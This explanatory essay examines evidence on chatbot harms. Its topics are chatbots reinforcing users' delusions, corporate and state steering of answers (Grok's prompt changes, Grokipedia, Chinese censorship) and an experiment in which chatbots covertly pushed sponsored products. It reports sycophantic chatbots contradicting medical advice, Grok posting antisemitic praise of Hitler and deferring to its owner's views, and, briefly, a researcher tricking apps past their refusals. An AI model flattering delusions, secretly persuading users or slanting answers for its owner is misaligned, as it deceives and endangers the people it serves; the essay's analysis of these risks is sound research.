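A single case can show how hard it is to separate the causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at a London emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. The chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. But he had also taken drugs that can cause psychosis on their own, and Shah and Morrin treat the chatbot as one factor among several.

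Mania also makes it harder to judge cause, because manic people sleep less and talk more. A manic user may spend all night with a chatbot because he is already ill, and his family may mistake the long sessions for the cause of his illness.

Reports that people volunteer are weaker evidence, though they give more detail. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from people who knew a user. Delusions appear in 55% of them, but this figure can't be used to estimate the risk to an ordinary user, since people without a problem had little reason to write in. Of the second-hand reports, 60% mentioned that the user no longer recognized that they were ill, compared with 22% of the first-hand ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed logs from people who reported harm, also an unrepresentative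 sample, and found that many had come to believe the chatbot was conscious.

Some headlines go well beyond this evidence. Harrison Dupré (2026) covers a paper from *JMIR Mental Health* in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, under a headline saying that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. The paper draws on existing research, so it can't offer stronger evidence that chatbots cause harm than the studies it collects.

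Still, the evidence that chatbots make some people worse is moderately strong. Doctors in different countries have described the same pattern, and the chat logs contain encouragement that could plausibly strengthen a delusion. The evidence lacks a comparison with similar patients who did not use a chatbot.

### The four-week trial

Researchers can make groups of users comparable by assigning people to different chatbots at random. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, did this with 981 adults in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They divided participants into nine groups, each with one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (any topic, set personal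 topics or set impersonal topics).

The participants rated their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use of it. On average, they were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. The study can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

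The comparisons between groups are more informative. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on the five-point dependence scale than those who typed, and were slightly less lonely. This goes against the idea that a more human-like chatbot must create more dependence. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones did.

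The voices changed how long people talked, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore conceals any harm that an expressive voice does by keeping people talking. The longer use is arguably the trial's clearest finding about cause, and it helps plaintiffs who say that companies can design a chatbot to hold people's attention.

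Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, which was the result that drew most attention. But Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to heavy use. They adjusted for initial loneliness, which helps, though a person whose relationship broke down in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and end up lonelier. Most other research on problematic use has the same limitation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that such use correlates with mental health symptoms.

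The trial also involved much lighter use than the lawsuits do. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, about an eighth of the time Adam Raine's parents allege he was spending on ChatGPT. The average participant was 40 years old, and the trial did not measure delusions or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI therefore can't use it to show that long use is safe for a troubled teenager, and it does little to help the Raines prove that such use is dangerous.

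### Trials in which chatbots helped

Some of the evidence that chatbots can help comes from randomised trials with an untreated group, which makes it stronger in that respect than the evidence of harm. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) summarises early trials in which chatbots that followed written rules reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. It also describes a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that found moderate to large improvements in depression and distress, and notably good results for generative chatbots. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth reported a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot they had built for therapy. Over four weeks, its users' depression and anxiety improved more than those of people on a waiting list.

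Most of these chatbots had a narrow therapeutic purpose, and the Dartmouth team monitored the conversations. People who confide in ChatGPT have neither protection. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* identifies potential benefits of the mental health apps Woebot and Wysa but describes the evidence as preliminary and mixed. Trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list also tend to overstate its benefits, since people often feel better when they get any attention at all. And a month is too short to show whether users become dependent on the chatbot or stop looking for human help.

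### Has the overall rate changed?

No study described here shows that chatbots have raised or lowered the rate of suicide or psychosis in a population. This is only weak reassurance, because hardly anyone has had the data to check. Researchers would need to link the companies' data on who used which chatbot, how much and when, to health records held by hospitals and governments.

Sudden changes to a product can help researchers test whether chatbots cause harm. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, so researchers could compare how its heaviest teenage users fared afterward with similar teenagers who had barely used it. They would have to allow for the distress of losing a companion, which might make the ban look harmful at first even if it helped later.

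Plaintiffs don't need to show that the overall suicide rate has risen. A chatbot could push some people towards suicide and help others through a crisis, leaving the rate unchanged, and the families of those it harmed could still have a claim. Under the risk-benefit test, the company could count the benefits in its defence only to the extent that a safer design would have lost them. The tests by Transluce and by Moore and colleagues suggest that much of the danger was avoidable, since later models reinforce delusions far less often and people can still confide in them.

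## The argument that the companies behind AI are the main danger

The families in the lawsuits hold a company responsible for a particular injury. Some critics of the AI industry have a broader complaint, which would stand even if no conversation ever hurt anyone. They think a few companies now influence what everybody reads and believes, and that this is AI's main danger. Their corporate-control argument has five premises and a conclusion:

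1. A few companies run the chatbots that most people use.
2. People increasingly learn and reason through these chatbots.
3. The companies can steer the answers and profit from doing so.
4. Personalized steering is hard to notice.
5. Loss of control is speculative.
6. Corporate control is therefore the main danger.

If the premises about the companies are true, the companies have a worrying amount of power. But to show that this power is the *main* danger, the argument would have to compare it with the other dangers of AI, and it compares it only with loss of control. Someone who completely dismissed the fear of losing control of AI could still worry more about terrorists using it to design a virus than about corporate power.

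### Who makes the argument

Derek Levine, who writes about technology and US-China relations, comes closest to defending the whole argument, though he doesn't discuss profit. In a 2026 essay for Asia Times, he calls the focus on runaway AI misplaced. He thinks the more serious risk is that a few companies and states acquire "informational power" while everyone else loses a shared picture of reality. Unlike traditional media, which send everyone the same message, a chatbot can answer the same question differently for each person, so each can end up in a personalized "information world" without realizing it. He also worries that people treat the answers as objective, and that a foreign government could tamper with a model or its data.

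One danger Levine describes is that three companies could give everybody the same slanted answers, though people would still share a picture of the world to argue about. The other is that every user could get different answers and people would lose that shared picture, which could happen as easily with thirty companies as with three. He wants more competition, which would weaken any one company's hold on information but might leave people with even less in common.

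The claim about profit comes mostly from writing about social media. In *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, published in Scientific American, the media scholar Joseph Jones (2024) argues that companies collect data on people's habits, use machine learning to work out what would influence each person, and keep people "engaged" so that they produce more data. His main example is Facebook, which used AI to keep people on the site longer and, according to a whistleblower, found that provocative content was effective at this. Jones hardly mentions chatbots, so his evidence supports the claim about profit only if chatbot companies have the same incentives.

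The advocates also differ in why they dismiss loss of control. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed, in *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information*, thought in 2023 that the technology behind chatbots was peaking. He wrote that OpenAI was not working on GPT-5, and that models that learn patterns from data could not produce fundamentally new knowledge. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and language models have since proved mathematical conjectures that experts had failed to prove. His forecast was wrong, but his worry about manipulation doesn't depend on it. He fears that corporations and governments will use AI to distort how societies understand the world just as ecological and economic crises demand clear thinking. More capable models would make that distortion easier.

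In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine *Noema* around the end of 2025, James O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything) "a strategy for power". His argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. He says the executives who warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it, and that their warnings make them look indispensable while drawing attention away from algorithms that already manage warehouse workers and direct the police.

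His best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and he was soon back in charge. The episode also prompted Kenan Malik's column *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation* (2023). The *Observer* ran it and told readers in the headline to worry about the people who control AI. The episode shows that OpenAI's board could not restrain its chief executive, but it reveals very little about what ChatGPT tells its users.

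O'Sullivan's point about motives is also limited, because a company can profit from a true warning, as a locksmith does from warning about burglars. His conclusion is broader than Levine's, since he counts control of information as one harm among many, along with surveillance, biased algorithms and pollution. He prefers publicly owned computing and citizens' assemblies to more competition between companies.

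### What the argument takes from Shoshana Zuboff

O'Sullivan writes that the "speculative tyranny of superintelligence obscures the actual tyranny of surveillance capitalism". Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, popularized the term "surveillance capitalism" in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her account, Google discovered around 2001 that it was collecting more data about people's behavior than it needed to improve its search engine. It used the surplus to predict what they would click on, and sold those predictions to advertisers. Other companies copied it. They then moved from predicting behavior to shaping it, because predictions are most reliable when the company helps make them come true. In one of her examples, businesses paid the makers of the game *Pokémon Go* to bring players to their doors.

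Jones's argument follows hers almost step by step, and Levine's point about hidden "algorithmic choices" also resembles her description of companies that know a great deal about people who know little about them. Chatbots could give companies even more personal information. A search engine records that someone looked up divorce lawyers, but that person may tell a chatbot why the marriage is failing, and the chatbot can tailor its reply to them.

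But Zuboff's account fits chatbot companies better the more they rely on advertising. Google's advertisers want users to do something specific, such as buy a pair of shoes. A chatbot company funded by subscriptions mainly wants users to keep paying, which gives it a reason to please them but no obvious reason to care what they believe.

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow objected in 2020 that Zuboff took the companies' sales pitch too seriously. He argued that advertising firms are much worse at changing people's minds than they claim, and that their real power comes from monopoly. The same objection applies to the corporate-control argument, because a company can steer a chatbot's answers without changing its users' beliefs very much. Only experiments on people can show how much those beliefs change.

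### Doubting superintelligence for other reasons

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most careful case for ranking concentrated power above superintelligence as a danger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to make factories more productive because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. They argue that even if AI keeps improving, a new model changes little until companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organizations reorganize. This delay gives people time to respond and keep control through ordinary means such as regulation, audits and limits on what an AI system may do by itself.

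They use "speculative" to mean that a catastrophe depends on assumptions nobody has yet tested well, and that research could show whether these hold. They don't mean that a catastrophe is very unlikely, and they refuse to put a probability on it because there are no similar past events to count. Their use of the word therefore offers little support for concluding that the danger is small.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance, a weaker press and concentrated power matter far more than a rogue superintelligence. It predicts that these dangers will be extremely serious but probably not existential. Narayanan puts it more bluntly in slides of the same title: "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

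Some of their views count against the corporate-control argument. They predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, this limits what a company can gain by steering its users. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they noted that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized by September 2025, while the harm from companion chatbots and sycophancy had surprised most observers.

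Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it matters which danger a government puts first. A government that fears superintelligence might license a few developers and ban downloadable models, which makes those developers easier to watch but also gives them control of the market. If it fears concentrated power, it might encourage many developers to publish their models, but then nobody can recall a dangerous one. Some policies help with both dangers, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies report failures, but a government still has to choose which danger to put first. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic rules doesn't extend to laws about harms that are already happening.

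The computer scientist Cal Newport and Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, are both skeptical about superintelligence, but neither argues that corporate control of information is the main danger. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport blames reckless experiments, such as the OpenAI hacking test in which AI agents attacked another company in the summer of 2026. Kaplan wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI, and in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* he is enthusiastic about most other uses.

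People who take superintelligence seriously can also fear concentrated power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, and that a company with a small early lead could turn that lead into permanent dominance if growth keeps accelerating. As a company gets better at making its models do what it wants, there is less reason to worry about losing control of them, but the company can also steer more precisely what they tell people.

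*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated influence alone is not a catastrophe or a permanent loss of power, and that anyone who predicts either must explain how the influence does harm and why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Levine and Jones describe a serious harm, a public that reasons badly and disagrees about basic facts, but they don't explain why it couldn't be corrected. Newspapers, courts, elections and rival companies would all have to fail before it became irreversible.

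### How few companies there are

A few companies run the chatbots most people use, which is the argument's easiest premise to check. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for its products, and Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT 56.6% of October's web visits to the seven largest chatbots, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, leaving 7% for the other four.

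Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The three leaders alone give

$$56.6^2 + 24.7^2 + 11.7^2 \approx 3{,}950$$

which is more than twice that threshold.

The size of ChatGPT's lead depends on how it is measured. According to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), the research firm Sensor Tower put its share at 46.4% at the end of May. That figure seems to be a share of all the chatbots' monthly users added together, so a person who opened ChatGPT once counts as much as someone who used it all day. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had more than 81% of all web and app sessions on six chatbots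 in September. ChatGPT's share of sessions is probably higher because its users return more often, and a chatbot that people consult every day has more chances to influence them.

The chatbot market has become less lopsided since 2025, and no company has locked in its lead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) described a loop in which more data makes a model better, a better model attracts more users, and those users supply more data. It warned that the resulting concentration would be nearly impossible to reverse. But ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026). Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of web traffic falling from about 76% to about 53% by the middle of the year.

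Much of what OpenAI lost went to Google, though, so the shift did little to spread power. Google also answers questions outside Gemini, through the AI summaries it places above search results. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that these summaries appear on nearly four in ten American searches. Counts of chatbot users leave them out and so understate Google's influence.

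The premise that people learn and reason through chatbots is only partly true so far. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of American adults said in February that they ever use ChatGPT, which includes people who have used it only once. The figure was 61% among those under 30 and 19% among those 65 and over. The Next Web reports that 95% of ChatGPT's users still use Google, where most of them presumably still see links to other websites. But the premise may become truer, since visits to news sites fell by 5% over the year while chatbot use grew by 57%.

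### Whether competition and free models spread power

Levine's remedy is competition, and many software developers would add free models that anyone can download, run and retrain. A developer makes this possible by publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Nobody else can then change how a user's copy answers or read what the user types into it.

These models are good enough to make the idea plausible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they are only months behind the best closed models. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the strongest of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and that the strongest American one was about six months behind. A lag of a few months makes little difference for most questions people ask a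 chatbot.

Supporters of open models have long argued that they protect against concentrated power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the research group fast.ai, warned that if safety rules restricted access to models, only groups rich enough to train one or unscrupulous enough to steal one would have the most powerful technology. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, goes beyond publishing models and calls for a shared research institution with enough computing power for frontier research, because such research has outgrown any single university.

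However, publishing a model does not ensure that people will use it. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in early 2026. DeepSeek publishes its models, but people who use its app still depend on the company, just as ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI. The strongest free models also come from China, where the government censors what chatbots say. The largest free models need expensive hardware, which most people would have to rent. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists control over cloud services, distribution and the models themselves among the sources of the big companies' power.

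Free models may do more good as a competitive threat to AI companies. If ChatGPT became openly partisan, a competitor could build a neutral service on a free model within weeks, and users could switch to it. Users have shown that they will leave ChatGPT; The American Bazaar reports that many people uninstalled it after OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense.

But that contract was in the news. If personalized steering is hard to notice, as the argument assumes, that also undermines the remedy, because people don't leave a company over something they can't see. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* similarly argues that power is most troubling when people can't understand a decision, get someone to review it or change providers, and that another product on the market doesn't solve this by itself. Competition works much better against steering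 if outsiders can test the chatbots and publish what they find.

Competition can also make chatbots worse by rewarding flattery. Users liked OpenAI's flattering update, so companies that compete for users have a reason to flatter them. A free model that anyone can retrain may have no limits on flattery. More competition would make it harder for any company to control what people believe, but it would not necessarily prevent the kind of injury the families describe in court.

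### What the lawsuits add

The lawsuits and the corporate-control argument both blame companies for what chatbots do to people's minds, but they concern different kinds of harm, so the first doesn't prove the second. The lawsuits are about harm by design, in which a company builds a feature for an ordinary commercial reason, such as bringing users back, and the feature injures some of them. The corporate-control argument is about control of belief, in which a company decides what it wants people to think and adjusts the chatbot's answers to persuade them.

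Nearly all the private suits described so far allege that a chatbot's design caused harm. Adam Raine's parents object to features such as ChatGPT's memory, but they don't claim that OpenAI wanted their son to hold any particular opinion. Robby Starbuck comes closest to alleging that a company tried to control what people believe. He claims, with little evidence, that Google deliberately biased its model against him.

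One way to tell the two apart is by what users end up believing. A company that controlled belief would move its users toward the same conclusion, even if each heard a different argument for it. Sycophancy leads users to different conclusions, because the chatbot agrees with what each person already suspects. Jacob Irwin came to believe in a theory of faster-than-light travel, and Stein-Erik Soelberg came to believe that his mother was plotting against him. Neither belief helped OpenAI, so their cases fit Levine's fear of fragmented reality better than his fear of concentrated power. The test is imperfect, because a model's training text can also lead it to push all its users in one direction by accident.

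The suits support some of the argument's premises. OpenAI's release and withdrawal of the flattering update showed that one company can change the tone of advice to hundreds of millions of people within days. If the allegations are true, some users also trusted a chatbot over their families and doctors, and a company that wanted to mislead such people could easily do so. Discovery might also produce internal documents, which outsiders rarely see, about what the companies were trying to maximize when they trained their models.

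Verdicts for the families would still do little to show intent, because neither strict product liability nor negligence requires it. Most victims of belief control also couldn't bring a suit like these. A voter whom a chatbot nudged toward a tax policy has no injury that a court would recognize, and a company that openly favored the policy would have a strong First Amendment defense. Courts can therefore deal with harm by design much better than with the danger that worries Levine.

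The flattering update also gives some support to the rival fear, loss of control. Literary Hub's *The story of humans versus machines* argues that the important question is who picks the objective an AI system maximizes, and that this is usually whoever owns the capital. OpenAI picked the objective in this case but got behavior it hadn't intended. The company still had control, because it could restore the earlier model. But a company that can't reliably predict how its chatbot will treat people is less able to steer their beliefs than the corporate-control argument assumes.

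## Grok, advertising and state censorship: who steers a chatbot's answers

Elon Musk has publicly complained about the opinions in answers from Grok, the chatbot his company xAI runs on the social network X, and has promised to change them, whereas OpenAI did not intend its flattering update to promote any opinion. When a user asked Grok in 2025 to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, in line with Musk's views, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Grok is the best-documented case of a company steering its chatbot, partly because few owners announce such changes.

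### Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

*The New York Times* measured how far the changes went. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*, reporters put 41 political questions from a survey organization to Grok repeatedly, each time with a different system prompt that xAI had used. By 11 July 2025, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Rewriting a prompt takes very little effort, but xAI could not predict all the effects.

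The crudest change came on 14 May 2025, when Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that one user who wanted to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within hours. More than a day later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted somebody had got around its review process. xAI promised new checks and said it would publish its prompts.

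xAI had blamed an unauthorized change once before. In February, X users discovered that somebody had altered Grok so that it would not name Musk as a spreader of misinformation, according to PolitiFact. If the company's explanations are true, its management had less control over Grok than the corporate-control argument assumes. That is little comfort to users, since one employee could apparently change the answers that everyone on X received.

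People noticed the May change quickly because Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball and wrestling. An instruction that applied only when somebody asked about South Africa would probably have lasted much longer.

In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler the same day.

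xAI said these posts were caused by a software update on the evening of 7 July that added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The instructions were active for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X. Its engineers experimented with them and blamed a line about not being afraid to offend "politically correct" people, and two others telling Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. They concluded that together these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech. This looks more like sycophancy than propaganda, and it embarrassed xAI.

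Musk also blamed the underlying model. He wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's problems through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, Maginative reports. The company had said in its statement that the fault was independent of the model. Both explanations could be partly right if the instructions brought out a tendency that Grok had learned in training. Deleting the instructions would then have left that tendency in place.

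The new model, Grok 4, came out within days and sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, he got a long comparison of both sides.

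The system prompt didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model had learned who owned xAI and used the owner's opinions as a guide to its own. xAI gave almost the same explanation, saying the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what the company or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. A chatbot can therefore follow its owner's politics without anyone having told it to, which makes it difficult to prove intent from the answers alone.

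### Why a small change is harder to catch

Willison could see that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's posts because it displayed its searches. If xAI had instead trained the model on those posts, the model could have given the same answer with no search to reveal their influence.

A small shift also takes many more questions to detect. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to favor one side of a tax debate in 51% of answers, up from 49%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance, an outsider would need roughly

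$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

answers from each version, where $p$ is the average share (here 0.5) and $\delta$ is the shift (0.02). That comes to 9,800 answers from the old version and 9,800 from the new one. A jump from 25% to 75% would need only 16 from each.

Asking 20,000 questions by computer is fairly cheap. Knowing to test questions about taxes is harder, and so is getting access to the old version after the company has replaced it. A tester who found the shift would still not know whether the company intended it.

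### Grok and Grokipedia in 2026

Before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

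These figures exaggerate what voters encounter. Sizov (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the researchers used the companies' interfaces for software developers, and that the ordinary apps refused to answer. Parikh later got largely matching recommendations from the apps, but he had to trick them. Forcing a model to choose also makes its lean look stronger, because a model with only a slight preference can pick the same party nearly every time. Only 8% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for election information.

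The study suggests that Grok's recommendations depend on web search. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. When it had access, its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X in 41%. A company could therefore shift a chatbot's politics by changing which websites its search tool favors, without changing the model or the prompt.

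Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, is an example of steering in public text. It launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and Musk promoted it as a competitor to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), the first full comparison of the two, found that Grokipedia cited more sources per article but that a larger share of them were unreliable. The paper also found 42 citations of the Nazi website Stormfront, which Wikipedia never cites.

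Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. They used a program that estimates, sentence by sentence, whether the author seems to support conservatives or liberals. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's biography sounded more conservative than Wikipedia's. For Democrats this was true only about half the time. Among politicians who had served in Congress, the gap between the two encyclopedias followed a simple rule:

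$$\text{shift to the right} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{ideology}$$

Ideology here is a score based on votes in Congress, negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. A Republican at 0.5 moves about 0.18 to the right, and a Democrat at −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates everyone's politics instead of favoring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of their supporters. But their formula also adds the same rightward push to everyone's score, so the result is not even-handed.

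They also looked for direct favoritism. Musk's political fund, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans in their sample. These politicians' biographies did not lean further right, by more than chance could explain, than those of 31 other Republicans in similarly contested races. With so few politicians, the test could have missed slight favoritism, but it would have caught a large effect. The program also can't distinguish taking a side from describing a politician's positions.

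Readers have little chance of correcting Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found that no article they checked had changed since 24 April, and that 13,002 suggested edits were waiting in a queue. xAI had not announced any change. By March, other AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, had cited the site about 356,000 times. That is far fewer than Wikipedia's 25 million or so, but people who avoid Grok can still get Grokipedia's version of events from a competing AI system.

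### Advertising

Advertising gives companies a more ordinary reason to steer answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ads were reportedly bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Google had already put ads in the AI summaries above its search results. Chatbot companies are therefore becoming more like the advertising businesses that Zuboff described.

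*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares AI companies' promises about advertising. OpenAI says ads appear below ChatGPT's response with a clear label, don't influence the answer, and are shown only to people on its free and cheapest plans. Microsoft also separates ads from Copilot's answers. Anthropic promises that Claude won't have ads and that advertisers won't influence what it writes.

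In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what would happen if a company broke such a promise. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to each choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

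| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Moving sponsored books to the front of the chatbot's list had little effect compared with telling it to sell them. This is reassuring about the ads that companies say they are running, which stay outside the answer, but only if companies keep that promise. Labels barely reduced the effect of the sales pitch. Telling the chatbot to hide the pitch made it less effective, but only 14.6% of those shoppers reported noticing any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot wasn't told to hide it.

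The stakes were low, since readers were only choosing between novels. People may be more careful when choosing a mortgage or a medicine. Most of those who had wanted to keep their book rather than take a $1 bonus still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship, so it is debatable how much the persuasion harmed them.

Ads also give companies a reason to exploit what users confide. In Noel v. Perplexity, the plaintiff alleged that the AI search company Perplexity, along with Meta and Google, had disclosed chatbot transcripts for targeted advertising. The plaintiff withdrew the lawsuit before any ruling (Batt, 2026, *April 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis*), so it remains unclear whether such claims can succeed. The allegations concern who sees a conversation, and a company could sell that information without changing its chatbot's answers.

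### Governments

In China the state decides much of what a chatbot may say. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

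Another possible explanation is that Chinese models learn from Chinese text that is already censored. Pan and Xu found two reasons to doubt that this is the whole cause. The Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics, and asking in English instead of Chinese changed the refusal rate less than switching to an American model did. But Pan and Xu compared existing models, so they could not observe the same model with and without the rules.

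Companies under the same rules also behave differently. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,030 sensitive prompts and counted only 13 clear refusals. People who adopt a free Chinese model to escape American companies' control may therefore get heavy censorship or very little, depending on the model.

A government can also influence the chatbots of companies it has no power over. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a widely used collection of training text closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share reached almost 24% among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions. They then gave a small American model extra training on the scripted articles. After only 6,400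 of them, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's.

Commercial models show the same pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about China without knowing which language each question was asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favorable to the government 75% of the time. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it, and the Chinese state may not have planned it either. But governments now have a reason to publish material to influence chatbots' answers.

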